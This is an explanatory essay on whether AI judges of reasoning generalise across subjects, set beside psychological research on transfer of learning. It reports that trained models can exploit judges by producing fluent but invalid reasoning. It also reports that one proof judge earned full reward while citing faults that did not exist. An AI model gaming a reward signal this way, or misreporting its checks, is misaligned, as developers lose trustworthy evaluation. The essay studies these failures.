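# Do judges of reasoning quality generalise across domains, or only seem to?

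## What are judges of reasoning, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

A judge of reasoning is a model that reads a problem and a written solution, and returns a score or a verdict on the solution. The solution includes the whole chain of written reasoning and the final answer. Most judges are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, or are adapted from one. The need for them grew as language models began to work through problems in writing before answering, because these texts are long and there are far too many for people to read. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, uses "reward model" and notes that "verifier" and "evaluator" can refer to the same thing. Here, "judge" covers all of these, as well as an ordinary language model prompted to grade solutions.

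Developers have trained many judges on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and so supply training labels cheaply. They would also like to use judges on subjects where no such program exists. Whether this works depends on whether a judge has learned a general ability to recognise sound reasoning or something narrower that correlates with sound reasoning in the training data.

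### One faulty solution and three kinds of judge

Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, and Tim gets 20% off for bundling them. How much does Tim save? A language model answered that the bundle costs $10 × 80% = $8, so streaming costs $18 and Tim saves $42. This counts $10 for both bundled services instead of $10 each. Together they cost $20, or $16 after the discount, so Tim saves $34. The rest of the arithmetic is fine, and the text reads well.

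Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, gave this solution to two judges. Developers make a judge by further training a pretrained language model, called its backbone. Both judges had the same sort of backbone, which in the paper's mathematics experiments was Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. One judge gave the solution 0.999 out of 1, and the other gave it 0.0015.

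The judge that gave 0.999 was an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers were right and produces one score per solution. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for such judges, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They trained one model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions for every training problem, marked each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. In the usual version of this training, the penalty for a score r is −log r when the solution was right and −log(1 − r) when it was wrong. The penalty for a score of 0.999 would be about 6.9 on the cable solution, against 0.001 on a right one. Training on this penalty pushes the score down, but the label doesn't identify the missing "each" as the mistake. As Cobbe and colleagues note, a solution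 that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same label as a good one.

A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. These labels are expensive to collect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark some 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a judge built from GPT-4 to predict the marks. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the step scores, which gives the judge's estimated probability that every step is correct. If such a judge gave 0.97 to the opening line about cable and 0.05 to the $8 step, the product would be below 0.05 however the later steps scored.

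The score of 0.0015 came from a generative judge, which writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. (A judge that outputs only a number is discriminative.) The generative judge went through the cable solution line by line, worked out that the bundle should cost $16, marked the $8 step as incorrect and ended with "No". Its score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" at that point, averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. Zhang and colleagues trained it on checks that another model wrote with a reference solution in view, keeping only those whose verdict matched the known mark, so this judge's training also ultimately depends on final answers.

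A capable model can be prompted to act as a generative judge without any extra training. Zhang and colleagues found that this did worse than their trained judges, though they prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, which newer systems have long since overtaken. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge of mathematical proofs by rewarding it for marks close to those of human experts, who gave each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. They noticed that the judge could get full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low mark while citing faults that did not exist, so they trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real. This raised the average quality of the written analyses, as rated by the second judge, from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the marks stayed the same, so comparing the two versions on marks alone would have missed the difference.

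### What people use judges for

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-N, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the one the judge rates highest becomes the answer. Zhang and colleagues used their generative judge to choose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. GSM8K is the collection of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published, and the source of the cable question. When Cobbe and colleagues sampled more solutions per problem, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall. They attribute this to the wider search eventually turning up wrong solutions that the judge rates highly.

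Weighted majority voting is less exposed to a single bad score. It adds up the judge's scores for all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Suppose three solutions to the cable problem say $42, with scores of 0.99, 0.10 and 0.10, and two say $34, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70. Plain majority voting picks $42 because more solutions give that answer, and best-of-N picks it because of the 0.99. Weighted voting picks $34, which totals 1.50 against 1.19 for $42. The practical gain is less clear. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that weighted voting had an error rate about one percentage point lower than best-of-N, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain. Voting also needs final answers that match exactly, which rules out proofs and essays.

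Developers can also use a judge's scores as the reward when training another model. Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model to solve word problems. When they trained it only on solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% of the model's correct-answer solutions still contained a reasoning error. When they trained it on the solutions that an outcome reward model scored highest, the figure was 5.5%. Shao and colleagues used their judge's scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs, and the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is the most demanding use of a judge, because training moves the other model towards whatever the judge scores highly, including faulty reasoning.

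### A correct answer, a valid argument and a persuasive text

An answer is correct when it is true. An argument is valid, in the sense that matters for judges, when each step follows from what the problem gives or from earlier steps, whether or not anyone believes the conclusion. A text is persuasive when it leads its reader, human or machine, to accept it. Correctness, validity and persuasiveness are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in mathematics.

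Uesato and colleagues give an example of a correct answer without a valid argument. Tyrion changes face masks twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model's solution reaches the correct answer, 12, but states that there are "2 days in a day". More recent models also make such errors on much harder problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 were right and free of error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but a false step in the reasoning. A rule that rejects a solution only when its final answer is wrong would pass all 130 clean solutions and catch 83 of the 107 flawed ones. Averaging the two rates gives a respectable score of 0.888, even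 though the rule misses all 24 solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning.

How much those 24 matter is debatable. In eight of them, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip that could not change the answer. Only two solutions had a real gap in the argument for the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) similarly traces which steps in a reasoning model's output depend on which, and finds that 79.6% of the erroneous steps never connect to the final answer and only 14.4% carry through to a wrong one. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still end in the correct answer, partly because models correct themselves along the way. Containing a false step is a much less serious fault than relying on one, and a judge trained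 to detect either fault will not automatically detect the other.

Valid reasoning can also lead to an answer that is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

Whether a wrong solution is persuasive depends on the judge. Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best judge so far, and sent them to their human labellers as the most instructive cases. The cable solution was persuasive in this sense to one judge but not the other. The problem has persisted since the models of 2023, and *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that process reward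 models may reward fluent but incorrect solutions.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a text with a correct answer and a bad argument in impressive language. In the puzzle, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution, which a model was asked to write, cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency" to reach 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, because the solution asserts its answer without deriving it. One could defend the grade, since the solution does mention, amid the jargon, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which confirms the answer. Validity is sharply defined in formal logic, but a grader of ordinary prose often has to decide how much of an argument the writer has actually given.

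### Domains and distances

A domain is a subject, such as algebra, contract law or genetics, with its own body of knowledge and its own conventions for what counts as an acceptable step. The terms for carrying a skill from one domain to another come from psychology, which has studied such transfer in people for over a century. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained one, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it except abstract structure. *Cognitive Training*, a critical review of attempts to raise general ability through practice, illustrates the difference with learning algebra, which would show near transfer if it helped with geometry and far transfer if it helped with Chinese. For a judge trained on grade-school arithmetic, competition mathematics would be fairly near and contract law far.

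Distance has more than one dimension, though. The psychologists Barnett and Ceci, whose scheme *A Special Issue Introduction* summarises, separate a change of knowledge domain from changes in physical setting, time, purpose, social setting and modality. Testing a judge in a "new subject" may change the subject and little else. The solutions may come from the same language model as before, with the same numbered steps, confident tone and box around the final answer. These are surface cues, meaning features such as length, layout, vocabulary or tone that accompany good reasoning in the training data without making it good. A judge that relies on them can keep using them in law or biology, and its results will look like far transfer.

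### Three explanations of a good score

Suppose a judge trained only on mathematics grades genetics solutions well. It may have learned to check validity in a way that does not depend on the subject. It may respond to surface cues that good solutions in both subjects share. Or its backbone may have learned genetics during pretraining, so that the judge can compare the final answer with what was learned there, without checking the argument. People who say that a judge generalises usually mean the first explanation, that training in one domain has made it better at telling valid from invalid arguments in another.

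An invented test shows that accuracy is weak evidence of which explanation is true. Every question asks whether two parents of given blood groups can have a child of some other group, and states the rules: each parent passes on one of two gene copies, group O appears only when both copies are O, and A and B both show when both are present. Three imaginary judges grade five solutions. The first checks whether the steps follow from the rules, the second accepts any solution with numbered steps, and the third accepts any solution whose answer matches the one its backbone model has memorised.

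| Question, and the solution's answer | Argument | Layout | Validity judge | Surface-cue judge | Prior-knowledge judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents O and O, child A? "No" (right) | Valid | Numbered | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Parents A and A, child O? "No" (wrong) | Invalid | Plain prose | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Parents AB and O, child O? "No" (right) | Invalid: "O is a rare group" | Numbered | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
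| Parents A and B, child AB? "Yes" (right) | Valid | Plain prose | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Parents A and B, child O? "Yes" (right) | Valid | Numbered | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects: its memory is wrong |
| Agreement with the answer key | | | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

All three judges score 80%. The validity judge loses its point for correctly rejecting a bad argument, which the answer key counts as a mistake. The scores would differ with another mix of questions, but there is no reason to expect an ordinary test set to contain the right mix, so telling the explanations apart requires tests designed for that purpose.

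Real judges probably combine all three. Even within mathematics, the early evidence was mixed. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small judge could rank a much larger model's solutions well, but suspected that it relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking thoroughly. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model, trained only on final-answer marks, agreed with human labels of the individual steps 85% of the time and with the final-answer marks only 77% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to check steps. They warned against reading too much into this result, because bad steps seldom lead to the right answer in school mathematics but may do so more often in other domains.

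It matters which explanation is right because judges are most wanted where nobody can check the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how training with automatic checks has driven progress in mathematics and code, while creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with many actions often have no single right outcome to check against. Learned judges are used there instead, and their scores are proxies for the quality people care about. Developers already use such judges for both kinds of task. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a generative judge supplies the reward for training a small model on mathematics and also on instruction-following tasks that no rule can mark. Where answers can't be checked, a judge that checks validity would still be useful, but one that relies on surface cues would train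 other models to produce those cues. A judge that relies on prior knowledge would be reliable only within the limits of that knowledge, so it would fail on unsolved problems, which is where Shao and colleagues think checking matters most. They point out that people can find faults in a proof without having seen a correct one.

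## How far does learning carry over in people?

Schools in Europe and America long taught Latin and geometry even though few pupils would ever need to write Latin or prove a theorem. Teachers believed that studying these subjects strengthened memory, attention and reasoning in general, a belief known as the doctrine of formal discipline. The hope that a judge trained on mathematics has learned to recognise sound reasoning everywhere is similar. Psychologists have been testing the doctrine for more than a century.

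### Shared elements and general principles

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the doctrine experimentally. They used "function" loosely, for anything from spelling and multiplication to chess playing, morality and reasoning. In one experiment, four people practised estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres. Before and after the practice, they also estimated other magnitudes, including the areas of triangles in the same range. Thorndike and Woodworth found that the benefit fell away quickly, even on material very similar to what people had practised. If practice had strengthened a general faculty for judging size, people should have improved about as much on everything they estimated. Improving one function could even make a related one worse, an effect called negative transfer.

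The study had only four participants and no untrained group for comparison. The missing group is a less serious problem than it might seem, because the experimenters reported that transfer was small. People often do better on a test the second time they take it, which would have made transfer look larger than it was.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks have identical elements. On this view, Latin can help with French because the languages share vocabulary and grammar, but it doesn't help with calculus. The theory has held up well as a rough guide, but "element" is vague. Whenever transfer occurs, someone can point to a shared element afterwards, so we can use the theory to predict transfer only if we can list the elements in advance.

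Charles Judd thought that how far learning carries over also depends on what people understand. In *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence* (1908), he described schoolboys throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Water bends light, so the target is not where it appears to be. Judd taught one group the theory of refraction and left the other to learn by throwing. At 12 inches the two groups did equally well. When Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly while the others kept missing. For a given line of sight, the correction needed at 4 inches is a third of that needed at 12, so a habit learned at 12 inches makes the dart miss.

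Anyone who had tested the boys only at 12 inches would have concluded that the theory made no difference. The three imaginary judges of blood-group solutions pose the same problem, since their identical scores don't show how they differ. Judd solved it by changing the depth of the water, which the principle covers but the habit doesn't.

Singley and Anderson's *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989) brought the two views closer together. It kept the idea of identical elements but took the elements to be mental rules of the form "if this is the goal and the situation looks like this, do that". In their experiments, people learned one text editor and then another. The keystrokes might be entirely different, but a rule such as "if the next change is further down the page, go to that line before doing anything else" applies to both. Singley and Anderson could predict how much time a person would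 save on the second editor by counting the rules it shared with the first. These elements can be quite abstract, so they can include a principle like Judd's.

For judges, it is also more useful to ask what rules they have learned. Suppose that training on mathematics has taught a judge something equivalent to the rule "if an amount goes into a total, check that it is not already in there". That would help with a lawsuit in which the claimant asks for lost sales and also for the profit on those sales. A rule such as "if a line contains a multiplication, redo it" would not help there, though it might be just as useful on school mathematics.

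A rule of this form also has an "if" part, so someone can learn what to do and still fail to recognise when to do it.

### Having the knowledge and noticing that it applies

The best-known experiments on this failure use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path. Weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

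Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story to read before the puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads leading to it. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. Among people who had read no story, 8% found the converging-rays solution. Among those who had the story in front of them and were told to try using it, 76% found the solution, wholly or in part.

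In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak took away the instructions. People memorised three stories for what they thought was a recall test, and only the general's story was relevant to the puzzle that followed. Of the 12 people who also read a sentence saying that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 solved the puzzle. Only three of the 15 who did not see that sentence solved it, and Gick and Holyoak judged that perhaps only one of the three had connected the story to the puzzle. Both groups remembered the story equally well, recalling on average 32 to 34 of the 43 points the experimenters had divided it into. So most of the people who failed had the relevant knowledge in memory, and could presumably have used it, but didn't notice that it was relevant.

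The contrast was less extreme when people read only the general's story. Of these, 41% solved the puzzle unprompted, another 35% solved it after the hint, and 24% never did. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give typical solution rates for such studies of about 10% with no story, 30% with a story, and 75% with a story and a hint. The difference between the first two rates suggests that about a fifth of people use the story without being prompted. Even that may be too high, because people who get a story and then a puzzle in the same session may guess that the two are connected. Pedone et al. (2001) say the design is valuable because it separates retrieving the earlier case and noticing its relevance from working out how its parts correspond to the new problem.

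In 1983, Gick and Holyoak gave some people two relevant stories. The second was about a fire chief who has a ring of firefighters throw their buckets of water at a blaze all at once. These people wrote down how the stories were alike, then did better on the rays puzzle than people who had read one relevant story and one irrelevant one. Those whose descriptions captured the idea of converging forces did best. The improvement could have come from the comparison or just from the extra example, so Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, varied the two separately. They also tried putting a delay and an unrelated task between the stories and the puzzle.

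| What people read and did | When the puzzle came | Solved before the hint | Solved in total, including after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant stories, compared | At once | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant stories, not compared | At once | 16% | 74% |
| One relevant and one irrelevant story, compared | At once | 16% | 53% |
| One relevant and one irrelevant story, not compared | At once | 25% | 30% |
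| Two relevant stories, compared | After 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% |
| Two relevant stories, compared | After a week | 7% | 47% |

Among people who read two relevant stories, those who compared them solved the puzzle without a hint far more often. After the hint, those who had not compared them did just as well. Comparing the stories therefore seems to have helped people notice the connection, with no sign that it helped them use it. The advantage disappeared after people spent half an hour filling in an unrelated questionnaire. Only 11% then solved the puzzle without a hint, about what one would expect from people who had read nothing, yet 71% could solve it once they had the hint. These groups were small (47% is nine people out of 19), so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The drop after a delay is better supported, because earlier work by Spencer and Weisberg also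 found it.

Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got people to make the connection after a week, but they had to change the test as well as the training. They used three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions that directed attention to the relevant parts, and reworded the puzzle to bring out what it had in common with the stories.

Holyoak and Koh found much more transfer when the subjects of the two problems were closer. Their participants had come across the tumour puzzle and its solution in a psychology course. Three to seven days later, in a seemingly unconnected experiment, they read about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A laser could mend the filament, but at full strength it would break the glass. Without a hint, 81% suggested converging lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbook had left out the tumour puzzle.

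This is probably because a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. Holyoak and Koh suggest that people faced with a new problem recall whatever shares enough features with it, including features that have no bearing on the solution. They call those irrelevant features surface features, and call a feature structural if changing it would change which solutions work. If the hospital had only one ray machine, for example, the puzzle would look almost the same, but the general's plan would no longer solve it. Surface resemblance strongly influences which earlier case people think of. Once somebody has pointed the case out, structural resemblance matters more for whether they can use it.

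A judge of reasoning has a slight advantage over the people in these experiments, because it is always prompted to assess the solution. This is a hint to look for mistakes, but a very general one. It doesn't reveal that a claim for damages contains the same addition error as a grocery bill the judge was trained on. A judge could therefore fail on a new subject even though it had learned the right check in training. A more specific prompt would then improve it a good deal, but wouldn't help much if it had never learned the check. Hints can thus help diagnose a failure as well as fix it, provided they don't give away the answer.

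### More than one kind of distance

The army and light-bulb examples also show why "far transfer" is awkward to measure. The light-bulb problem came days after the lesson and in another setting, but it was close in subject. The general's story came only minutes before the puzzle but was remote in subject, so it is unclear which example involves further transfer.

In *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), Barnett and Ceci argue that the question has no single answer and that researchers had spent a century comparing studies that were not comparable. They describe nine dimensions on which the studies differ. Six are the changes of context already described, such as a new subject or a new setting. The other three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, which can be a fixed procedure or a general principle; the change in performance being measured, such as greater speed, greater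 accuracy or a better choice of method; and the demand on memory, which is higher when people must recall what they learned and recognise that it fits, as well as carry it out. Gick and Holyoak's hint changed only the demand on memory, and the success rate rose from 20% to 92%.

For judges, as for people, whether learning seems to transfer depends on which aspect of performance is measured. A judge trained on mathematics might put biology solutions in roughly the right order but give nearly all of them scores above 0.9. It would do well at best-of-N, where only the order counts, and badly as a filter that accepts anything above 0.5. Experimenters using these two tests would correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the judge had transferred.

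Barnett and Ceci therefore think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Other researchers have estimated one for an important family of training programmes.

### What large reviews of cognitive training found

Cognitive training is the modern version of formal discipline. Its premise is that demanding practice, on memory exercises, video games, chess or a musical instrument, improves general abilities that people then use everywhere. Hundreds of experiments have tested this, many of them small. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses, each pooling many experiments, which together covered 332 samples and 21,968 people.

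They measured each effect by how much more the trained group improved than the control group, divided by the spread of scores before training. Suppose both groups start with an average of 100 on a test with a standard deviation of 15. If the trained group rises to 106 and the control group to 103, the effect is 3/15, or 0.20. (The exact formula also includes a small correction for sample size.)

Sala and colleagues built three models. The first, with 99 samples, covers the effect of working memory training on other memory tasks, which they count as near transfer. Working memory is the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. The second, with 119 samples, covers far transfer, the effect of the same kind of training on less closely related abilities such as reasoning, processing speed and language. The third also covers far transfer but adds video games, music, chess and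 games that involve physical exercise, for a total of 233 samples.

Each model has four versions, because two things can make a useless programme look useful. The first is a control group that does nothing in particular. People who spend weeks on a demanding programme may expect to improve and so try harder on the final test, but this control group has no such expectation. An active control group spends the time on another engaging and demanding task, so that both groups have similar expectations. The second is publication bias. With 20 people per group, which is typical in this field, a study has a good chance of reaching statistical significance only if the true effect is about 0.8 or more. If studies that find nothing stay unpublished, the small studies that are published will show effects that are much too large. One way to correct for this is to plot each study's effect against its standard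 error, fit a line, and read off the effect at a standard error of zero.

| Working-memory training | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, to reasoning, speed, language and so on | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Near transfer shrinks by about a third but remains. Far transfer was already small (0.12 is less than two points on the test in the example) and falls almost to zero. In the third model, too, the overall effect was zero after both adjustments. Music training clearly shows how much the choice of control group can change the measured effect, which was 0.19 across all 36 samples but 0.03 in the 18 samples with active controls.

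Where the main test for publication bias showed no clear effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero, which favours this conclusion by lowering the corrected figures for far transfer. This doesn't explain the 0.03 in the table, which involves no such correction. The results for healthy adults are slightly less clear than the average, because an effect of 0.09 remained with active controls and disappeared only after the correction.

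Even the near transfer may be less than it seems. Sala and colleagues think that people probably became better at tasks with similar cues and strategies, without any improvement in memory itself. Similarly, a judge could score better on a second mathematics test only because its solutions contain the same few kinds of error.

### What the comparison should be

The experience with control groups applies almost directly to judges. Imagine that an untrained backbone, prompted to grade biology solutions, is right 70% of the time, and that after training on mathematics it is right 76% of the time. Some of those six points may not come from better recognition of sound reasoning, because the training also taught the model the format of a verdict and roughly what proportion of solutions to reject. A suitable active control is a second copy of the backbone, trained for just as long on the same solutions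 but with the marks shuffled among them. The proportion of right and wrong marks stays the same, but the copy cannot learn which solutions deserve which mark. If it reaches 75% on the biology solutions, only one of the six points comes from learning to tell good solutions from bad ones.

Comparing different judges is even less informative. Sala and colleagues point out that some people excel in several fields without any transfer between them, because people of high general ability learn most things faster. A judge with a strong underlying model will also tend to do well in both mathematics and biology, whether or not training in one helped with the other.

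### Objections to the sceptical view

*Cognitive Training*, in which Gobet and Sala defend these findings, concludes that far-transfer effects do not exist. Many researchers in the field disagree. In 2019, 48 of them, led by Green, argued that because types of training differ, each should be expected to have its own pattern of effects, which an average over all of them would hide. Gobet and Sala reply that this can be tested. If some programmes worked and others didn't, results would vary between programmes by more than chance allows, and in the combined data they don't. This reply is good where there are many well-controlled studies, but weaker for chess, where Sala and colleagues had only three samples with active controls.

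Music has been the most contested case. Bigand and Tillmann, in *Near and Far Transfer: Is Music Special?* (2022), reanalysed the data behind a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and argued that the data do support a small benefit. The dispute is partly about which comparisons to include, and the effects are so small that neither answer would support the idea that music trains the mind in general.

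A more serious limitation, for the question of judges, is that these programmes rely on practice rather than teaching people a principle and showing them where it applies, as Judd did with refraction. A judge's training is closer to practice, since it learns from thousands of solutions marked right or wrong, but the marks at least concern the quality of reasoning, which memory exercises don't involve. The reviews do not cover courses in logic and statistics, which teach the rules of good inference explicitly.

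Others object to the way psychologists test for transfer. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* notes that some researchers think transfer is very hard to find, some think it is everywhere if one knows where to look, and some would give up the concept. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), trace part of the disagreement to tests in which people must solve a new problem alone, with no chance to look anything up or try again. They prefer to measure how well earlier learning prepares people to learn something new. In one example, fifth-graders and college students each drew up a plan to protect bald eagles, and neither group's plans were any good. When asked what they would want to find out, the children asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked about the ecosystem that eagles depend on. Judging only the plans missed this difference, which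 would have mattered once the groups had time to learn more. The example can't show that education caused the difference, because the groups also differed in age and much else.

Researchers could test a judge trained on mathematics in the same way. Besides measuring how well it grades biology at first, they could train it on a few marked biology solutions at a time, do the same with an untrained copy of its backbone, and count how many solutions each needs to reach a given accuracy. If the judge needs 50 and the untrained copy needs 500, the mathematics training has carried over, even if both started with the same score on biology.

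## Can people learn to judge arguments on any subject?

In most experiments on transfer, people solve problems. A judge only has to assess someone else's solution, and the ability to do that may transfer more widely or less widely than the ability to solve problems. Psychologists have studied the ability to judge mainly by showing people short arguments and asking whether the conclusion follows.

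### When logic and belief disagree

Suppose that nothing addictive is inexpensive, and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be. Few people would believe this conclusion, but the argument is valid. It doesn't follow from the same premises that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although this is obviously true. The premises could both be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

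Arguments of this type, in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories, are called syllogisms. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students four kinds of syllogism, combining valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They told the students to assume all the information was true and to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

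| Share of students who accepted the conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because one believes its conclusion. The design varies belief and validity separately, so it shows how much each matters. In the third experiment, the students responded to logic, but more to what they already believed. Validity raised the acceptance rate by about 35 percentage points on average, and believability raised it by about 50.

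Students in the third experiment were right 97% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but when the two conflicted they were right only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A test that used only the first kind of argument would have made them look excellent at logic. Testing judges on ordinary sets of mathematics solutions has much the same weakness.

The bias remained in the third experiment even when Evans and colleagues stressed that "yes" was the right answer if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, so the students had not simply misread the task. In the second experiment, embedding the premises in a newspaper-style passage rather than presenting them alone made no difference. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 people were slower and less accurate when validity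 and belief conflicted.

Whether people believe a conclusion affects their judgment of an argument more when the argument is invalid. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is selective scrutiny, in which people check the logic only if they find the conclusion hard to believe, so they accept bad arguments for believable conclusions. The other is that people misunderstand logical necessity, and feel entitled to go by what they believe when the premises allow a conclusion without forcing it. These problems need different training, because someone who doesn't check the logic needs to make a habit of it, while someone who misunderstands necessity needs it explained.

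The students' explanations of their answers partly support the idea that many of them did not check. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers aloud. On the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 25 of them mentioned both premises, and 24 of those accepted it. Of the 23 who did not mention both, only five accepted it. Some may have been justifying an answer they had reached in another way, and the pattern was weaker in the third experiment. Lambell, Evans and Handley summarise the findings in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*. They write that belief had most influence on students who referred first to the conclusion, while those who began with the premises reasoned better. A judge that begins by deciding whether the final answer looks right could make the same mistake.

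### Teaching a principle of statistics

Belief bias is a fault in people with no special training, so it doesn't show whether teaching can make them better judges. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tried to teach the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples tend to resemble the population more closely. Their first experiment involved 347 adults and high-school students. Some read a four-page explanation and watched the experimenter draw samples of gumballs from an urn, some read three everyday problems with worked answers, and some did both. The training took about 25 minutes.

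All participants then answered 15 problems to which the law applies. Many of these involved judging someone's reasoning. In one, a traveller called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each. Based on his results, he decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which machine pays better. Participants had to comment on Keith's reasoning. A good answer points out that Keith has seen far fewer plays than the old man.

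People with no training used a statistical idea in 42% of their answers. The figure was 56% after the explanation, 54% after the worked problems and 64% after both. Among answers that used a statistical idea, the share that used it properly also rose, from 54% with no training to 71% with both kinds. Another group, given only a one-sentence definition and a brief example, did hardly better than people with no training, so the trained groups had gained more than a reminder that statistics might be relevant.

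People also improved on subjects that the training had not covered. Fong and colleagues used problems from three areas: obvious games of chance, measurable matters such as sports results and car repairs, and personal impressions, such as which college a student would like. In the first experiment, all the worked problems were about measurable matters, but people improved about as much in the other two areas. In a second experiment, with 166 university students, each trained group saw examples from only one area. The untrained group gave statistical answers 53% of the time, compared with 72% to 81% for the trained groups, and people did no better in the area they had trained on than in the others.

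This is much broader transfer than people showed with the story of the general and the tumour, but the conditions were easier. The test came straight after the lesson, and the trained groups read in their booklets that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. Gick and Holyoak had found that a hint of this kind produced most of the improvement. The answers also suggest that noticing when to use statistics was still harder than using it. Across all groups in the first experiment, people reasoned statistically on 75% of the problems about games of chance but only 33% of those about personal impressions. When they did use statistics, they used it about equally well on both kinds of problem.

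Fong and colleagues therefore ran a test with no hint and no visible link to the training. They telephoned 193 men on an introductory statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last, and said they were surveying students' opinions on sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that an award-winning season is partly luck, so the next is likely to be closer to the player's usual level. In the first-week group, 16% gave an answer of this kind, compared with 37% in the last-week group. On a similar question about early-season batting averages, the shares were 50% and 70%. The course made no difference on two other questions, so the training carried over only some of the time, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why.

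The training also made people more likely to complain that a sample was small when it was in fact large. On three of the seven problems that could reveal this error, trained people made it about 16% of the time and untrained people about 10%. Counting only the faults that people caught would not have revealed this, and it would not reveal that a judge has learned to object too readily.

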